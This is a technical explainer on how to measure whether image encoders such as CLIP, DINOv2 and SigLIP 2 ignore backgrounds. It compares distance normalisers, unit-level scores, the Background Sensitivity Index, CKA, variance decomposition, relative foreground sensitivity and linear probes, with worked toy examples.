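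Timkey and van Schijndel tested only language models, so anyone scoring an image encoder should first check whether single coordinates dominate its distances. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports a related finding for images. It concerns the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that describes how each output number responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In CLIP and in two encoders trained on unlabelled pictures, DINOv2 and MAE, a few directions account for most of this response. In another encoder, Barlow Twins, the response is much more even. This doesn't establish that single coordinates dominate distances in image encoders, because a direction can mix hundreds of coordinates and a background swap is far from a tiny change.

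### What to divide by

A background swap moves encoder A's vector by 2 and encoder B's by 0.2, so without a normaliser B looks a tenth as sensitive. But any linear head for A works equally well on B if its weights are multiplied by 10. Kvinge and colleagues make the general argument that multiplying an encoder's output by a positive c, and having the head first divide by c, leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies all raw distances by c. Rescaling can therefore give a nonzero raw distance any positive value without changing the network's predictions.

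They remove the problem by dividing by M, the average distance between the vectors of distinct images. For a picture x and a set of G transformations g, let f̄(x) be the average of the vectors f(gx) over all the transformations. Their latent-space deviation is

E = (1/M) × average over x and g of ‖f(gx) − f̄(x)‖.

In the main experiments, Kvinge and colleagues used eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees as the transformations. They used 50 random images for the average and 200 for M, and found that using more images for the average did not change the results substantially.

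They also point out that their framework doesn't cover changes of background, because these form no known symmetry group, unlike rotations. One can still use the same calculation by letting f̄ be a bird's average vector over a pool of backgrounds, but the score then depends on which backgrounds are in the pool.

The formula measures distance from an average, so its values are smaller than distances between pairs. With two backgrounds, the average lies halfway between the two vectors, so Encoder A's deviation is 1/4.77 = 0.21, half of the 0.42 in the table. Both figures are correct, but they are not comparable.

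The choice of images used to compute M matters just as much. If they were all waterbirds, encoder A's vectors would differ only by background, M would be 2, and the paired score would rise from 0.42 to 1. A reference set that included cars, kitchens and insects would probably lower a real encoder's score. When Kvinge and colleagues tested networks on unfamiliar kinds of images, they computed M from those images rather than the training data, because a later user of the frozen encoder would be applying it to such images.

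Other normalisers give the score a different meaning:

- Dividing by a same-type control, as Sahoo and colleagues did for margins, shows whether a change of background type has more effect than any change of scene.
- *ResVision* compares the response with the variation inside a single scene, a cosine distance of 0.37. A small square added to the picture moved the final vector by more than this once the square was about four pixels wide.
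- Dividing by the response to a change of bird gives a ratio of two sensitivities.

### When the ranking reverses

These choices can change the order of the encoders as well as the size of their scores. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and ten others whose layers have 45-degree rotations built into their design. All twenty recognised more than 98% of the test digits. The networks with built-in rotation were more invariant than the ordinary ones when measured by Euclidean distance, but less invariant when measured by cosine similarity.

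When Kvinge and colleagues left out the normaliser, the reversal disappeared, and plain cosine similarity again favoured the networks with built-in rotation equivariance. They suggest that rotated copies of a digit do lie closer together in those networks' representations, while different pictures lie further apart in those of the ordinary networks. They also consider another explanation, that exact equivariance may be poorly suited to a measure that ignores vector length.

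The form of the cosine score may contribute as well. It divides one similarity by another:

− (average similarity of a rotated picture to f̄) / (average similarity of distinct pictures),

with lower values meaning more invariance. Take two invented networks. In the first, the similarities are 0.95 for rotated copies and 0.3 for distinct pictures. In the second they are 0.99 and 0.6. The scores are −3.2 and −1.7, so the first network looks more invariant. Converting the similarities to distances before dividing gives 0.05/0.7 = 0.07 and 0.01/0.4 = 0.03, and now the second network looks more invariant.

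Dividing distances is also safer than dividing similarities, because an average similarity can be negative or close to zero. The average similarity between encoder A's distinct pictures is −1/3, so the similarity formula gives +2.8, and the sign no longer has its intended meaning. The average can't be negative for a network such as ResNet50, whose final features are never negative, but it may still be close to zero and make the score unstable.

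Some results hold when the distance measure changes. Kvinge and colleagues compared how four networks of the ResNet family respond to mirror images, using two distances. SimCLR, whose training explicitly pulls the vectors of a picture and its mirror image together, was the most invariant by both. DINO also learns without labels but lacks that kind of objective, and its rank relative to two networks trained with labels depended on the distance. If two encoders swap places when the distance changes, the results don't establish which is more invariant.

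### Scores for single units

A researcher can also score each number in the vector separately. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, introduced the idea for the networks of that time. They treat each unit as a detector that "fires" when its value passes a threshold, and they set the threshold so that the unit fires on about 1% of random inputs. Then they find the inputs that excite the unit most, transform them, and see how often it still fires:

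- L = the share of those transformed inputs on which the unit fires
- G = the share of random inputs on which it fires
- S = L / G

To apply this score to backgrounds, one would take the pictures that activate a unit most and paste their birds onto new scenes. A unit that kept firing on 60% of the composites would score 0.60/0.01 = 60, out of a possible 100. A higher value means more invariance, whereas on the other scores it means less. Dividing by G keeps useless units from scoring high, since a unit that fires on everything has L = G = 1 and scores only 1.

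Goodfellow and colleagues took many of their transformations from video, comparing an image patch with the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. In one-layer networks, the average score was 25.9 without regularisation (constraints on the size or activity of the weights and units) and 32.4 with the best settings. At a threshold of 1%, these scores mean that the units kept firing in roughly 26% and 32% of the neighbouring frames.

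The score for a whole network is the average over only the best-scoring fraction of units, because different units may be invariant to different things. In *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kanazawa, Sharma and Jacobs (2014) used the top 20% to show that their design, which applies each filter at several sizes, produces features that respond less to an object's scale. This average is a reasonable test of whether a network has learned any invariant features, but a risky way to predict whether a classifier will be robust, because the classifier's head may use all the units, including the 80% left out of the score.

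Quiroga and colleagues object that nobody has justified the 1% threshold or given a method for choosing the fraction, and that "firing" has limited meaning in modern networks. They use variances instead. For each unit, they fill a table with one row per picture and one column per transformation. In the present case that means a row for each bird and a column for each background. Then:

- transformation variance, TV = the average variance within a row (same bird, different backgrounds)
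- sample variance, SV = the average variance within a column (same background, different birds)
- normalised variance, NV = TV / SV

A value of 0 means that the unit is invariant to the background, and a value of 1 means that it varies as much with the background as with the bird. Quiroga and colleagues caution that intermediate values have only a relative meaning, because there is no proper theory of approximate invariance. An NV of 0.5 therefore means only that the unit varies half as much with the background as with the bird.

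In encoder A, a single unit makes the average NV infinite. The bird coordinate has TV = 0 and SV = 18, so its NV is 0. The background coordinate has TV = 2 and SV = 0, so its NV is infinite. Quiroga and colleagues assign infinity in such cases, and 1 to dead units, which never vary. Where a unit detects the same pattern at many places in the picture, they average the variances over those places before dividing, because the separate ratios can vary wildly. Doing the same across encoder A's two coordinates gives 2/18 = 0.11.

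They also define a version that replaces each variance with the average distance between all values in a row or column. It suits units whose values fall into separate clusters, for example because they respond only to certain classes. The printed formula includes each value's zero distance to itself, which lowers the score when there are few backgrounds. With two backgrounds and a thousand birds, these zeros make up half of the distances in each row but almost none of those in each column, so the score is about half of what it would be if only distinct pairs were counted. Adding backgrounds therefore raises the score even if the typical distance between them stays the same.

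### Averaging the movements or moving the averages

The order of averaging matters for whole vectors too. One can measure how far each bird's vector moves and average those distances. Or one can average the vectors on land, average those on water, and measure the distance between the two centres. Zaazou and Thomas chose group centres for their Background Sensitivity Index (BSI), which they introduced in 2026. For the landbirds, set A holds their pictures on land and set B holds the same birds on water. With centres μ_A and μ_B and variances σ_A² and σ_B²,

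BSI = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

They do the same for the waterbirds and average the two results.

The distance between the centres can never exceed the average distance that the birds' vectors move, and it can be far smaller. For example, a unit might respond to the contrast between a bird and its surroundings. Moving a dark cormorant from a shady forest to bright water raises the unit's value by 2, and moving a white gull the same way lowers it by 2. The group centre doesn't move, so BSI is 0, although each bird's vector has moved by 2. A high BSI means that the background shifts the whole group in a common direction, but BSI can be low even when individual vectors move a lot.

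The paired average has the opposite weakness, because it counts every movement, including the random scatter that any new scenery causes, which averages out of the group centres. Reporting both figures separates a common shift from movements that differ between birds. The distribution of the paired distances is also worth reporting, since an average of 2 could mean that every bird's representation moves by 2, or that one in ten moves by 20 and the rest do not move. The average does not distinguish these cases, and the second would be worse for the affected birds.

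BSI divides by the spread within the group, which depends on more than the background. If an encoder starts to place all landbirds close together, σ_A and σ_B shrink and BSI rises, even if the land and water centres are as far apart as before. If it starts to distinguish species more finely, the spread grows and BSI falls.

### The missing factor of √d

Zaazou and Thomas do not specify in their definition how to compute a single variance from a set of vectors with d coordinates. One can sum or average the variances of the coordinates. The average is d times smaller than the sum, which makes BSI √d times larger. This factor is about 23 for CLIP's usual output of 512 numbers and about 28 for SigLIP 2's 768.

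The published values suggest that the variances were averaged, not summed. Zaazou and Thomas report a BSI of 30.4 for the original CLIP encoder. If they had summed the variances, then by the algebra of the same-type control, the mean squared distance between two different landbirds, one on land and one on water, would be 1 + BSI², or about 925, times as large as for two landbirds on the same type of background. The encoder would then represent all landbirds on land almost identically, which is implausible because it can tell many species apart. With averaged variances, the factor is 1 + BSI²/d, or about 2.8, which is believable.

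This also affects comparisons between encoders. SigLIP 2 has a BSI of 36.8, about a fifth higher than CLIP's. If the variances are averages, dividing each value by √d gives 1.34 for CLIP and 1.33 for SigLIP 2. The apparent difference in background sensitivity would then come entirely from the number of dimensions. Anyone who reuses the index should sum the variances, or at least state which version they used.

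### The index in use

Zaazou and Thomas introduced BSI to check whether their training method makes encoders ignore the background. The method pastes each bird onto ten random backgrounds, averages the resulting vectors, and trains the encoder to map the bird to that average whatever the background. A matched control trains on the same kind of composites but learns the class labels in the ordinary way. The table also includes PruSC, an earlier method that keeps only part of a trained network.

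| Encoder | BSI, CLIP | BSI, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary further training on Waterbirds-100% | 38.5 | 45.1 |
| PruSC | 31.4 | 34.9 |
| Matched control | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| Background-invariance training | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The vectors within a column presumably have the same length, so the unknown factor cancels. The new method reduces CLIP's BSI by 28.2 points, but the control alone reduces it by 20.6. Much of the improvement therefore comes from training on birds against random backgrounds. The bird-specific targets account for the rest and reduce the score to less than a quarter of the control's.

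The low final score is also close to the training objective, which minimises the cosine distance from composites of one bird to a common target. The birds and scenes come from the same two photograph collections as Waterbirds. A small distance between the group centres on such composites confirms that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence about other objects or unedited photographs.

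The rise from 30.4 to 38.5 after ordinary training is harder to interpret. Training on data where the background always matches the label could well increase the shift between land and water. But training on two labels may also pull each class together, which would raise BSI by shrinking its denominator. Reporting the distance between the centres and the spread separately would show which happened.

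### Comparing whole datasets

Another family of scores compares two complete sets of vectors, for instance those of the original pictures and those of the same pictures without their backgrounds. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put the vectors of the original pictures into a matrix X and those of the edited pictures into a matrix Y, one row per picture in the same order, and subtract each column's mean. In the linear version,

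CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets have the same arrangement, up to rotation and overall size, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. CKA is a similarity, so a high value suggests that removing the background made little difference.

CKA does not measure how far the vectors moved. Swapping the background of every land picture for water shifts all of encoder A's vectors by 2 in the same direction, but CKA is still exactly 1 because subtracting the means removes the shift. Real encoders may respond to backgrounds partly with such a common shift, and CKA cannot detect that part of the response.

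CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. Suppose removing the background sets encoder A's second coordinate to 0, so that the pictures' vectors move from (±3, ±1) to (±3, 0). CKA is then 0.99, even though the second coordinate has lost all its information. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, gives every direction equal weight, however little the vectors vary along it. Its mean squared correlation in this example is 0.5.

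Cadet, Aloufi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal*, applied both methods to frozen image encoders. They used a segmentation program to make an object-only and a background-only version of each picture. They also made a version with only a central disc and one with only the border around it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CCA similarity to the originals was highest for the object-only pictures in every encoder, ranging from 0.24 for MAE to 0.40 for a network trained with labels.

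The two methods gave different results for DINOv2 on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures in 101 object categories. Every pair of versions had a CKA above 0.64, including the object-only and background-only pictures, which share no pixels. The central discs and the backgrounds had a CKA of 0.77, although they were not very similar by CCA.

Encoder A can produce a high CKA between pictures with no pixels in common. If a dataset has every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, the bird-only pictures fall into two clusters and the background-only pictures fall into the same two, so CKA is 1. Adding the mismatched combinations in equal numbers lowers it to 0, with the same encoder. CKA therefore depends on how strongly objects and backgrounds are associated in the dataset. Caltech-101 seems to have such an association, since a linear classifier on DINOv2's vectors got 89% balanced accuracy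 from the backgrounds alone, against 97% from the full pictures. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the backgrounds within each class may be too uniform. The outline of the missing object could also have helped the classifier.

They added a test that does respond to a common shift. For each CIFAR-100 picture, they found the nearest vectors and counted how many came from the same version of the dataset. For a background-only picture, for example, they counted other background-only pictures. In MAE, more than 80% came from the same version, so the editing itself separated the pictures into groups. In DINOv2 and the network trained with labels, the figure was only about 40% for the originals and the object-only pictures.

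## Comparing the response to background and to foreground

The invented encoder B turns every picture into (±0.3, ±0.1), where the bird determines the first sign and the background the second. Encoder C, also invented, outputs (±0.1, ±0.1) by the same rule. Swapping the background moves either encoder's vector by 0.2, so both have the same raw background sensitivity. But changing the bird moves B's vector by 0.6 and C's by only 0.2. In C, a duck on a lake is therefore as far from the same duck in a wood as from a woodpecker on the lake.

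Dividing by the average distance between pictures partly separates the two encoders, giving 0.42 for B and 0.88 for C. But that average depends on everything else that varies in the pictures. If C had a third output that was +1 for day pictures and −1 for night pictures, the average distance would rise from 0.23 to 1.25 and the background score would fall from 0.88 to 0.16, which would look like a large gain in invariance. The foreground score would also fall to 0.16. Only the two scores together show that the encoder still responds equally to birds and backgrounds.

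Pohl and colleagues use a similar pairing in their account of the brain. For example, neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, respond to an object's category but not to its orientation. Under their definition, demonstrating invariance requires showing that the response's dependence on the feature of interest explains any dependence on the nuisance variable. In ordinary photographs, a bird detector will respond more over water because more waterbirds are there. The detector is invariant to the background if, once we know the bird, knowing the background doesn't help predict the detector's response.

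### Splitting the variance

One way to put both responses on a common scale is to divide up the total variance of the vectors. *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (2015) does this with rendered pictures, giving each factor of the scene a share and leaving a remainder. For birds and backgrounds, place every bird on every background and arrange the vectors in a table, with one row per bird and one column per background. Then:

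1. Average all the vectors to get the overall mean, m.
2. Average each row and subtract m. This is the object effect, a(o).
3. Average each column and subtract m. This is the background effect, c(b).
4. Subtract all three from each vector. What remains is the interaction, r(o, b) = f(x(o, b)) − m − a(o) − c(b).

The mean squared length of each part is its variance, and the three variances add up to the total:

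V_total = V_object + V_background + V_interaction.

They add up because the object effects average to zero over the birds, the background effects over the backgrounds, and the interactions along every row and column, so all the cross terms cancel.

In encoder B, the bird coordinate is +0.3 or −0.3 equally often, so its variance is 0.09. The background coordinate has a variance of 0.01, so the background accounts for 10% of B's total variance. In C, both variances are 0.01, and the background accounts for 50%. Neither encoder has any interaction between bird and background, because the background shift is the same for every bird.

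A single unit with the following outputs has all three parts.

| | Water | Land | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Woodpecker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The object effects are +2 and −2, so their variance is 4. The background effects and the interactions are all +1 or −1, so each set has a variance of 1. The object therefore accounts for 67% of the total variance, and the background and the interaction account for 17% each. The unit responds to the background only when the picture contains a duck, and the interaction measures this difference between the birds.

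The interaction belongs to the response to the background as much as the background effect does. If each swap draws the new bird or background at random from a large pool, the expected squared distances are:

- new background: 2(V_background + V_interaction)
- new object: 2(V_object + V_interaction)
- both new: 2(V_object + V_background + V_interaction)

Adding the first two distances, subtracting the third and halving the result gives the interaction variance. A study that measures each kind of swap can therefore calculate the whole decomposition from three averages. Reporting only the duck unit's background share, 17%, would leave out half of its response to backgrounds. *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* notes that a small remainder indicates that a layer largely keeps the factors separate.

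The method fails on data in which birds and backgrounds are correlated. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, encoder C produces only (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), so the bird and the background each explain 100% of the variance. Composites avoid this only if all the birds appear on the same set of backgrounds. Sampling new backgrounds for each bird is enough for a swap test, but it leaves most combinations of bird and background without an image. PUG: Animals has rendered images for every combination of animal and background.

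The shares also depend on which birds and backgrounds are in the table. A pool of sparrows will produce a smaller object share than a pool that runs from sparrows to pelicans, even in the same encoder. A large object share may not help with the task, because it includes differences in pose and plumage that a waterbird classifier doesn't need. One can split the object variance further into differences between the two classes and differences among birds of the same class. Splitting the background variance the same way separates the effect of land versus water from the variation among scenes of one type, as the same-type control does for swaps.

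Zaazou and Thomas mapped CLIP's vectors for composite scenes in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The pictures grouped first by background and then, within each group, by type of bird. After training for background invariance, the pictures separated almost entirely by type of bird. UMAP distorts larger distances, so the maps suggest which factor dominates but don't measure how much each contributes.

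### Noise inside and outside the object

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), the best-known score that compares foreground and background. RFS does not use distances. The paper also introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. Paid workers outlined every object. The researchers froze each encoder, trained a linear head on RIVAL10, and then added random noise to the pixels either inside or outside the outline. They used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the 0–255 brightness scale, and ran ten trials per picture at each level.

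If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the foreground, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two, then

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)).

A positive RFS means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap between the two accuracies that their average allows. If accuracy is 60% under foreground noise and 80% under background noise, the average is 70%, and the largest possible gap is 60 points (40% and 100%). The actual gap is 20 points, so RFS is 0.33. Accuracies of 90% and 95% also give 0.33, because their average of 92.5% allows a gap of only 15 points and the actual gap is 5.

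The adjustment makes it possible to compare a network that is robust to noise with one that isn't. It works less well when accuracy is very high or very low. Accuracies of 98% and 99% again give 0.33, but on RIVAL10's test set the one-point difference comes from about 50 pictures. If foreground noise reduces a classifier to guessing among the ten classes, at about 10% accuracy, while background noise leaves it at 30%, RFS is only 0.5, although the foreground noise has destroyed everything the classifier could use.

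RFS is calculated from accuracy, so it describes the encoder and head together. A background change that moves the representation vector a long way without changing any predictions doesn't affect RFS, and a different head on the same encoder could produce a different RFS. Noise also differs from a background swap because it makes the scenery harder to recognise without putting a misleading scene in its place. If accuracy drops under background noise, RFS can't show whether the classifier was using the scenery or whether noise anywhere in the picture disturbs the features the classifier computes from the object.

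Moayeri and colleagues found the lowest RFS in adversarially trained ResNets. Adversarial training alters each picture slightly, in the way most likely to cause an error, so that the network learns to resist such attacks. The result surprised them because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to attack. The ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets share the same designs and training pictures, so the training method is the likely cause. The strength of the attacks used in training made little difference.

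SimCLR had the next lowest RFS, and CLIP's encoders also tended to score lower than ordinary ones. The CLIP comparison is less controlled because CLIP was trained on a different and much larger dataset. In transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while in ResNets it stayed about the same. At low noise levels transformers sometimes scored below ResNets, so a study with only one noise level could have ranked either family higher.

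Adding the same noise to every pixel puts more total noise in a larger region, which could have biased the comparison. When the team repeated the test with equal total noise in both regions, the trends were nearly identical. They also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, and the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy. This suggests that their low RFS isn't just a reaction to random noise, although a flat grey background is also unusual. New linear heads trained on the grey-background pictures matched the usual accuracy only for transformers, so for the other encoders, at least part of the loss comes from the vectors rather than the head.

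An average over all the pictures hides large differences between classes. A version of RFS for single pictures uses the probability of the correct class in place of accuracy. For ships and birds, many of these values were negative in several models, which means that noise on the background lowered that probability more than noise on the object did. Moayeri and colleagues also examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a prediction. The maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and branches and bird feeders for birds. But their average overlap with the objects was about the same in all the models, so it didn't reveal the large differences in RFS.

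### Smooth deformations and noise of equal size

The best evidence that a relative measure can track performance better than an absolute one comes from a different kind of change. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, studied smooth deformations, which stretch a picture slightly as if it were printed on rubber. The deformations moved the pixels near the centre by about one pixel's width. For a network output f, a deformation τ and random noise η, they defined:

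- D = typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x) − f(z)‖²
- G = typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x) − f(z)‖²
- R = D / G

Here x and z are two test pictures, and "typical" means the median in the main results. The noise changes the pixels by the same total amount as an average deformation, so R is below 1 when the network responds less to a deformation than to an equally large random change. The normaliser cancels out of R.

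Before training, R was close to 1 in architectures that were modern at the time, and training usually reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1. In a simple network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, training increased R instead. The researchers then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the logarithm of each measure with the logarithm of the test error. They repeated the comparison on other datasets, in some cases with fewer architectures.

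| Dataset | D | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10 the error was roughly 0.2√R, so an R of 0.04 corresponds to an error of about 4%, and halving the error requires R to be four times smaller. The correlation of 0.97 is much stronger than the one for D alone. But the advantage is small on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, and on SVHN, D alone does better than R.

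The negative signs under G are more surprising, because they mean that the more accurate networks responded more strongly to noise. Petrini and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the label depends on only one direction of the input. Two training points on opposite sides of the class boundary may be close together in that direction but far apart in all the others. If a network ignores the other directions, its output must change steeply between these points to give them different labels, which makes it more sensitive to noise near the boundary. Low sensitivity to everything is therefore a poor sign, for much the same reason that encoder C is worse than B.

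Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, later summarised the finding as networks performing better when they are more invariant to deformations. On CIFAR-10, performance tracks relative stability much more closely than stability alone. The relative result concerns a network's final outputs, smooth deformations and ordinary test error, so it is not evidence about backgrounds, representations or worst-group accuracy. Its denominator is the response to random noise, whereas a background version would divide the response to a new scene by the response to a new bird. The 0.97 therefore can't be carried over to that ratio.

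### Whether every object moves the same way

Two encoders with the same background and foreground sensitivities can still respond to backgrounds quite differently. In one, changing the background from land to water may shift every bird's representation by the same vector, while in the other the shift may have a different direction for each bird. A linear head can easily ignore a common shift by giving its direction no weight, but it can just as easily exploit the shift, because that one direction separates land from water for all birds.

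*PUG* compares the difference vectors of different animals to measure whether the same change moves their representations in the same direction. Across nine models trained on pictures and text, the average cosine similarity between animals was 0.78 when the background changed, 0.15 when the animal's texture changed and 0.06 when its size changed. Most of the movement caused by a new background was therefore common to all animals, while a change of size moved their representations in almost unrelated directions.

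The connection with the variance decomposition makes 0.78 easier to interpret. Write each animal's difference vector as a shared part s plus an individual part uᵢ:

vᵢ = s + uᵢ.

If the individual parts are unrelated to each other and all the difference vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine is about

‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + average ‖uᵢ‖²).

So about 78% of the squared movement is shared, and the other 22% depends on the animal. The shared fraction is V_background / (V_background + V_interaction), which doesn't depend on the object variance or the overall size of the movement. Encoders B and C both have perfect alignment, 1, because the shift is always 0.2 in the second coordinate. Alignment therefore supplements the two sensitivities but can't replace either.

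Alignment can be low even when the response is regular. The models in *PUG* scale their vectors to length one, so the vectors lie on a sphere, where the same movement can point in different directions from different starting points. For example, if two vectors at right angles in a plane are both turned by 20 degrees, they move by the same rule, but their difference vectors are also at right angles, so the alignment is 0. The effect is smaller when the starting points are close together. *PUG* suggests that this may be one reason why the captions, which all follow one template, had higher alignments than the pictures: 0.87 for background, 0.81 for texture and 0.71 for size.

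*PUG* adapted its measure from Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, who studied changes such as shifting or rotating a picture. They scored the size of the response separately, as

(b − d) / b,

where d is the cosine distance between a picture and its transformed version, and b is the distance between one random picture and the transformed version of another. The score is 1 for perfect invariance and 0 if the transformed picture is no closer to the original than an unrelated one. An untrained ResNet18 was not invariant to shifts in position, but its difference vectors were aligned, so it was equivariant. Bouchacourt and colleagues attribute this to the network's convolutional design, which applies the same filters at every position. A distance score alone would have missed that regularity.

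### Whether a scene is the sum of its parts

A stronger hypothesis is that the vector of a scene is close to the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the background. The additivity score of Zaazou and Thomas compares the composite's vector (v_ob) with the sum of the vectors for the object alone (v_o) and the background alone (v_b), each of the three scaled to length one:

S = cos(v_ob, v_o + v_b).

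Among encoders that use ViT-B, a common transformer design, SigLIP 2 scored highest, at 0.91, and DINOv2 scored lowest, at 0.66. Zaazou and Thomas read the high scores of SigLIP 2 and CLIP as evidence that these encoders represent a scene as a nearly linear combination of object and background.

The difficulty is that S can be high without any addition. Suppose the composite's vector is simply a copy of the background's vector, as if the object were absent. If c is the cosine similarity between the object's vector and the background's vector, then

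S = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c)/2).

With c = 0 this is 0.71, higher than DINOv2's score. With c = 0.66 it is 0.91, the same as SigLIP 2's. c may well be high in such models because of the narrow cone. The study does not report c for the pictures, so we can't tell from the image scores alone how much of the 0.91 comes from additivity and how much from a narrow cone.

Zaazou and Thomas report the missing figure for text. They took 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp", encoded each word alone and the pair together, and computed the same score. The last column below shows the result of applying the copying formula to their average similarities.

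| Text encoder | Similarity of the two words | Additivity score | Score if the phrase copied one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, is clearly additive by this test. This is expected, since a phrase's Word2Vec vector is usually the average of its words' vectors. CLIP and SigLIP 2 score almost exactly what they would if the phrase had the same vector as one of its words. The larger SigLIP 2 model scores 0.85, below the 0.94 that such copying would give. Scores around 0.9 are therefore weak evidence for additivity when the words' vectors are this similar to begin with. The template "a photo of a", which the two models received with every word, probably made the vectors more similar. These encoders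 may well still be partly additive, and the scores don't show that they copy one word and drop the other.

Another of their results also supports additivity less than it appears to. Their training method averages an object's vectors over K random backgrounds, and they confirmed that the leftover variation from the backgrounds shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Averaging independent draws has this effect in any encoder, additive or not. In the decomposition, averaging over all backgrounds leaves m + a(o), the overall mean plus the object effect, however large the interaction is. The method may therefore work well even in an encoder that is far from additive.

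A simple improvement is to subtract the average vector of all the pictures before computing S, which removes the part of the similarity that every picture shares. Another is to also compute S with the wrong object or the wrong background in the sum. If the mismatched sums score almost as high as the correct one, the score gives little information about the scene's parts.

The most direct test needs no pictures of isolated objects or empty backgrounds. Take two objects on the same two backgrounds and compute

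q = f(x(o, b)) − f(x(o, b′)) − f(x(o′, b)) + f(x(o′, b′)).

If the representation is exactly additive, q is zero. Anything all four pictures have in common cancels, so representations can't produce a good result just by lying in a narrow cone. For random draws from large pools, the average squared length of q is four times the interaction variance, so dividing it by four times the total variance gives the interaction's share. Encoders B and C give q = 0 for every choice of pictures. The unit that responds to backgrounds only behind ducks gives 7 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 4.

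## Checking whether the background can still be read out

A head can use even a small background shift, and linear probes can detect whether one exists. One probe is trained to distinguish land from water using only the frozen vectors, and a second is trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The first shows whether the encoder has lost the background or only made its effect small, and the second shows whether it has kept the object.

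### Fitting the two probes

Each probe computes w · f(x) + c and chooses one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Training adjusts only w and c, so the encoder stays fixed.

Bird type and background must be independent in the probe's data. On the training pictures of Waterbirds-95%, a background probe could score 95% using only the bird, whereas it would score 50% if the four combinations of bird type and background were equally common. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, balanced their data by keeping every picture from the smallest of these groups and drawing the same number from each of the others. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the resulting weights, so that the result depended less on which pictures were discarded.

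The test pictures should show new birds in new scenes. A ResNet50 vector has 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, to 2,049 such vectors. High accuracy on the pictures used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the background can be read out. If the test pictures reuse the same scenes, the probe can score well by recognising thirty particular lakes, without having learned anything about water in general.

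Chance is 50% for two balanced classes, but a probe can beat chance even on an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fitted probes to networks with random weights. On pictures of coloured, textured shapes with seven classes of each feature, where chance is 14%, probes identified the colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet50. On pictures of large letters built from small ones, where chance is 4%, probes identified both letters with more than 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network. Water and land differ in colour, so a background probe would probably do well on an untrained encoder too. Comparing the probe's accuracy before and after training shows what training changed. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one feature, probe accuracy rose for that feature (unless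 it was already 100%) and fell for the irrelevant features, but stayed above chance.

### A shift of 0.1 that a probe reads perfectly

Suppose that along one direction of the representation, the land vectors are normally distributed around 0 and the water vectors around 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. A probe that separates them at 0.05 is five standard deviations from either centre, so it makes about one mistake in 3.5 million pictures. But if the representations of two unrelated photographs are typically 10 apart, the normalised background sensitivity is only 0.01, and the encoder would be classed as invariant under almost any threshold.

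For a shift δ and a spread σ, the probe's accuracy is

Φ( δ / 2σ ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Raising the spread from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the accuracy to 69%, although the shift is the same. The probe depends on the spread along the direction of the shift, whereas the usual normaliser includes the spread in every direction.

The shift can also be spread thinly across many coordinates. If each of 512 coordinates shifts by 0.01 between land and water and varies independently from bird to bird with a standard deviation of 0.05, a probe that reads one coordinate is right 54% of the time. A probe that adds up all 512 is right about 99% of the time, because the shifts add up while the random variation partly cancels. Yet the typical distance between two different birds only rises from 1.60 on the same type of background to 1.62 on different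 types.

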